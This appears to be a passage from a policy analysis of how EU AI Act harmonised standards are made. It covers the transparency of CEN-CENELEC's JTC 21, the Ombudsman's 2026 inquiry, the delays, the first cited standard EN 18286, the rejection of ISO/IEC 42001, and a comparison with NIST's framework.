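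CEN and CENELEC must report to the Commission every six months on the AI request, including on how they have helped small firms and societal groups take part. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all existing AI drafts. Their checklist covers, for example, whether a draft is consistent with EU law, whether its wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce its tests. The officials found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered.

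This is real supervision, and it came early enough for the committee to make changes. But one of the criteria fits AI awkwardly. Requirements are supposed to concern the product and not the competence or resources of the company, whereas a standard on quality management is about how a company organises itself. A checklist of this kind tests whether a draft is clear and matches the law, but it can't show the public which interests shaped the draft.

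The Commission argued that a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. It said that drafts, minutes and agendas have no legal effect, so the *Public.Resource.Org* ruling does not cover them. It added that it must refuse access to these documents because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

The first step is a fair reading of the ruling, but the second does not follow from it. A bill before Parliament has no legal effect either, but the public has a strong interest in reading it while it can still change. In a letter of April 2026, published by the European Ombudsman as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho noted that the Court had taken no position on whether the public interest might also require disclosure of agendas, minutes and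 lists of participants. The commercial argument is also much weaker for attendance lists than for near-final drafts, which could substitute for buying the standard.

Draft standards may soon become harder to distinguish from law. The Brussels Times reported that the October 2026 proposal would allow interim outputs of standardisation to support conformity. If companies can use unfinished texts to help show that they comply, the Commission will find it harder to argue that the public has no claim to see those texts.

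The Commission objected that the expert-group rules would shut out AI providers because they ban conflicts of interest, but this answers only part of the complaint. The Commission's 2016 decision on expert groups requires experts who sit in a personal capacity to be independent, but it also provides for members who openly represent companies or other interests. JTC 21 could adopt the second model, publish whom each expert represents and keep all its engineers. The Commission replied to the idea of publishing the groups' membership and documents only by saying that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

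Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's official summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She was satisfied that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to bring in more civil society groups. But she stressed that procedures for measures this important to EU law should be transparent. She encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to press the standards bodies for more openness, and suggested several ways to do so. The title of her office's announcement, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), gives the request for openness more prominence than the finding in the Commission's favour.

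The finding is good evidence that the Commission supervises JTC 21 with some care, because Anjinho had inspected documents that outsiders have not seen, including some from the standards bodies. But the Ombudsman can't investigate CEN or CENELEC, which are private associations, and her suggestions to the Commission are not binding. The organisations that keep minutes and names confidential still mostly decide whether to make them public.

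### The October 2025 fast track

While the inquiry was under way, CEN and CENELEC changed the procedure. With the AI standards well behind schedule, their technical boards met on 14–16 October 2025 and adopted what CEN and CENELEC (2025) called an exceptional package of measures. A small drafting group would finish six delayed drafts. A standard could also go straight to publication after a positive vote at public enquiry, without the formal vote that normally follows.

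The objection is that both measures weaken consensus. A small group can settle a text faster because fewer people can disagree. It also moves some of the drafting out of the working groups, where civil society experts felt they were making a difference, and gives those experts another group to follow.

Dropping the formal vote creates a different problem, because the national standards bodies then vote for the last time at the enquiry stage, on a draft that may still change. A committee that rewrites a clause in response to comments will publish wording that no country has voted on. If it leaves the draft alone to avoid this, the people who commented have little influence.

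CEN and CENELEC defended the package by reaffirming their commitment to inclusive and high-quality standards. In their favour, the public enquiry remains, a draft still needs the national bodies' approval, and the measures apply only to a set of AI standards. The national bodies also sit on the technical boards, so they had a say in giving up a vote. The Annex III organisations and the people who respond to enquiries had no such say.

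Scharpf's warning about consensus supports the standards bodies' use of the shortcut, because a committee that gives everyone time to object may never finish. The shortcut is not unfair just because it is fast, but its speed makes the missing records matter more. If a small group rewrites a clause after the last vote, its minutes and the names of its members may be the only way to find out why, and the confidentiality rules cover both.

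## Output legitimacy: whether the standards arrive and protect people

CEN and CENELEC adopted their fast track in October 2025 because the AI standards were late, and standards can protect people only once they exist. Engineers must then be able to apply them, and authorities must be able to check that engineers have done so. Good output also means that AI systems do less harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights as a result.

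A standard can benefit companies without helping anyone else. The European Commission's *General FAQ* promises providers legal certainty and a lower risk of legal challenges. A company that sells a hiring system has good reason to want this, but an applicant whom the system wrongly rejects gains only if the standard is sound. If a discriminatory system can meet the standard, the presumption of conformity makes that system harder to challenge. Still, a company that can't work out what the law requires is unlikely to protect anyone reliably, so a clear standard can help applicants too.

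### Two missed deadlines

The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, shows how far the work has slipped.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates its request |
| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the second deadline |
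| July 2026 | A new regulation postpones the high-risk duties |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites the first standard, EN 18286 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for listed uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The Commission and JTC 21 share the blame for the delay. The Commission made its request before the AI Act was final, so JTC 21 started writing standards for a law that could still change. When the Commission updated the request, it gave the committee about two months to deliver work that was already overdue. But JTC 21 had spent more than a year arguing over whether to adopt ISO/IEC 42001.

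By the summer of 2026 the Commission had not cited any standards, though most high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed the duties by sixteen months for the listed uses and by a year for AI in regulated products. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief by the Commission's in-house scientists at the Joint Research Centre, had described a transition period of two or three years. Providers now have three years and four months from the Act's entry into force for the listed uses, and four years for AI in regulated products.

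### How a private timetable moved a public one

In the regulation's preamble, the legislators cite the late standards, missing guidance and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for the postponement. They feared that keeping the original date would sharply raise the cost of compliance.

The Commission had first proposed a closer link, under which providers would have had to follow the high-risk rules only once the necessary standards and support tools were in place (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025). The proposal also set final dates after which the rules would apply anyway. Even so, when a job applicant gained legal protection would have depended partly on how fast a private committee worked, and companies that might welcome a delay hold many of its seats. There is no good evidence that anyone stalled on purpose, and companies that want legal certainty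 have a reason to hurry.

Parliament and the Council dropped the link and kept the final dates, which are now fixed. If the remaining standards are delayed again, the duties will still begin unless the legislators change the law a second time. This returns the decision to elected institutions, although they have now shown that they are willing to postpone duties when standards are late.

Without standards, providers could still have relied on guides or legal opinions, which, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* notes, may be available sooner. The European Commission could also have prepared common specifications. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, it said that it was concerned about the delay and might issue guidance to fill the gaps. The case for postponement is strongest for small firms, which would have had to pay lawyers to interpret broad duties that some countries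 had no authority ready to enforce.

The postponement makes the people whom AI systems assess wait longer for protection, and for some systems the gap will continue after the new dates. Under the Act's grace period, a provider that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin may keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hiring system that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore escape the duties that would bind an identical system launched a month later. The postponement gives providers sixteen more months to bring such systems to market. It reduces protection in the period before the duties apply, although Parliament and the Council describe their changes as leaving the level of protection intact, which may be true of the duties themselves.

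### The first cited standard and the missing ones

The Commission announced the citation of EN 18286 on 19 October 2026, as the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) identifies the act in the Official Journal as Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

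EN 18286 is the only harmonised standard for the Act so far. The other nine subjects in the Commission's request, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy, had no cited standard when Parliament's researchers updated their timeline. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It points their developers to a code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

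CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) promises consumers "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI" and credits ANEC, the consumer organisation, with contributing from the beginning. Better quality management may well lead to better systems, since a company that assigns responsibility for testing is more likely to test. But a well-managed company can still sell a hiring system that treats some applicants badly, and the standards that deal most directly with the system's data and accuracy are not yet available.

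The order in which the standards are arriving also helps small firms less than it could. Regulation 2026/1744 lets all small and medium-sized providers comply with the quality management duty in a simplified way, an option the original Act reserved for the very smallest. The first standard they have received therefore covers a duty that legislators have already eased for them.

Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, studied the burden on companies through in-depth interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI. They focused particularly on how start-ups and small firms were coping with standards still in draft. Working with drafts is difficult for a small firm because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A company has to read the drafts, decide which ones apply and set up the documentation, however many customers it has. If the draft then changes, a large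 company can spread the cost of the wasted work over more sales.

The interviews are useful evidence about firms, but at least two of the companies in the sample are not typical users of JTC 21's standards. Mistral is best known for general-purpose models, and Helsing is a defence company, although the Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. Because the researchers interviewed organisations that build AI, their work also can't show whether the people assessed by those systems would be better off under the standards.

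### The Commission's review of the drafts

The Commission's February 2025 review is a rare indication of the drafts' quality. The dozen or so reviewers came from the AI Office, the Joint Research Centre and the Commission's team for coordinating digital standards. They used a checklist that the Commission and CEN-CENELEC had agreed for the outside consultants who normally assess harmonised standards. The Commission plans to use the same checklist for the final assessment.

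The reviewers still found basic faults in the drafts' detail, scope and fit with one another only two months before the first deadline and nearly two years after the original request. If two standards overlap or leave a gap between them, a provider may follow both and still not know whether it has met the law.

The Commission says the exercise clarified its expectations for JTC 21, which is plausible, since the experts learned of the faults while they could still fix them. It also says the exercise confirmed that its own staff could do the job, but this is the Commission's assessment of itself. Its reply to the Ombudsman describes the faults too generally for an outsider to check whether JTC 21 has corrected them.

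The checklist may also discourage the committee from giving people firmer protection. Under it, drafters should write clearly and avoid interpreting legal requirements. If the committee put a figure on the "acceptable" risk in Article 9, it would arguably be interpreting the law. Leaving the word undefined, however, lets each provider choose what it means. The safest way to satisfy the checklist may be to specify how providers must decide what risk is acceptable and record their reasons, without setting a limit on that risk.

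### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit

The Commission's oversight most clearly changed the outcome when it rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a way to meet Article 17. It told the Ombudsman that the international standard and the AI Act had "foundational differences" in their concepts of risk and the purposes of their management systems.

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad. This makes sense for a company managing its business, because a new product may fail or may sell better than expected. The AI Act instead defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a provider of a hiring system can't treat higher sales as offsetting the risk of discrimination.

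SC 42's standard ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to assess how their AI systems affect individuals and society. But each organisation sets its own objectives and its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the management system is meant to help it meet those objectives. Article 17 requires a quality management system whose purpose is to ensure compliance with the Act. A company could therefore run an excellent ISO/IEC 42001 system and still fall short of what Article 17 requires.

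The Commission's oversight worked here, because it kept an unsuitable text from gaining legal effect even though large American firms wanted JTC 21 to adopt it. SC 42 wrote its standard for organisations in countries with very different laws, so its failure to fit Article 17 doesn't make it a bad standard. But the case is a fairly easy test of oversight, because the mismatch lay in the definitions and the stated purpose, which lawyers can compare on paper. A European standard that used the right definition of risk but prescribed a weak test would be harder to spot.

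Europe can still draw on international standards despite the rejection. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) recommend reusing international clauses where possible and writing precise European ones where EU law demands something different. That would save time, provided someone checks each borrowed clause for assumptions like the one about risk.

### Procedures without protection levels

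A standard may require providers to test for errors, document the results and manage the risks, but set no limit on errors. Critics such as Veale regard this as a failure to set a standard at all. If providers choose the limit themselves, a company can follow every step and still sell a system that often fails people.

Bisconti and Galisai reply that a general AI standard cannot contain meaningful limits for every sector. A rate of missed cases that would be tolerable in content moderation could be dangerous in medical diagnosis. They propose that general standards specify the test methods and the evidence providers must keep, and that separate profiles set the limits for each sector. For example, a profile for software that helps hospitals decide which patients to treat first could require it to detect a minimum share of serious cases. A rail profile could use the same family of tests with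 different limits.

Even the test methods are hard to standardise. An AI model may give different answers to the same question, so two laboratories can run the same test correctly and get different results. Bisconti and Galisai suggest requiring measured properties, such as the error rate, to stay stable when testers vary the conditions in a controlled way. They also want safety-relevant results reported with confidence intervals.

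Suppose a provider tests its hiring system on 50 qualified applicants from a minority group and the system wrongly rejects five, an error rate of 10%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 21%, so the true rate could be twice as high as measured. If the provider tests 400 applicants and the system rejects 40, the rate is still 10% but the interval narrows to between 7% and 13%. A standard that required the larger test would give authorities much better evidence, even if it didn't specify whether rejecting one qualified applicant in ten is acceptable.

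Procedural standards can therefore be worth having. The reply also justifies leaving a single limit out of a general standard, but it doesn't justify having no limits anywhere. But hiring may never get a profile. Regulation 2026/1744 calls on the Commission to request further standards for companies that must follow both the AI Act and EU product laws, such as those on medical devices. Its stated aims are to reduce legal uncertainty and costs, especially for small firms. Hiring and welfare decisions fall outside those product laws, so the uses where discrimination matters most are the least likely to get their own limits this way.

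Regulators and judges could set limits on error rates, as Gornet and Maxwell propose for unfairness. But a judge usually rules after someone has been harmed and has managed to bring a case. Until then, the provider's own limit applies in practice.

### What can be measured so far

Nobody can yet measure how the standards affect people, because the high-risk duties do not apply yet. A company may already follow EN 18286, but any change in its systems would be hard to separate from the effects of competition, customer demands or existing discrimination law. The best available evidence is about delivery dates, faults in the drafts and companies' concerns.

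Measurement will remain difficult after December 2027. The European Commission's *AI Act*, its overview of the law, warns that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, so it is hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged in a job or benefit application. Researchers would need error rates for different groups from before and after the duties began, and companies hold most of that data. Bodies that protect fundamental rights will be able to request some documentation through market surveillance authorities, but its usefulness will depend partly on which records the standards specify.

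### NIST and the government of the day

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework doesn't set protection levels either. It divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. But it was developed through a sharply different procedure from JTC 21's standards. The framework is free to read, and NIST developed it in public over about eighteen months, receiving around 400 sets of comments on its drafts from more than 240 organisations.

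Following NIST's AI guidance creates no presumption of conformity under federal law, but states can give the guidance legal weight. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 offers companies a possible defence if they substantially comply with the latest version of NIST's profile for generative AI and discover a violation themselves. A change to NIST's text can therefore alter a company's legal position in Texas without a vote by the state's legislators.

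In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. An elected administration has a stronger claim to speak for voters than a standards committee does, so the instruction is hard to fault on input legitimacy. Its effect on how well people are protected is less certain. The framework treats managing harmful bias as part of trustworthy AI, and NIST could delete the named references while keeping its advice on how to measure bias. But staff may become cautious about related subjects, and companies can't be sure that the guidance they build on will survive the next election. No single government could order a similar change in JTC 21, where many countries' standards bodies vote.

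NIST's newer work relies more on private standards bodies. In February 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, known until 2025 as the US AI Safety Institute, launched an initiative to encourage industry-led standards for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Under a project announced in 2025, NIST also gathers public comments, writes a preliminary standard called a "zero draft" and submits it to a private standards body to finish. The first subjects include testing and the documentation of data and models. People can comment without joining a committee, but only on the early text. If SC 42 takes up a draft, its national members will decide what the final standard contains, and readers will probably have to buy it.
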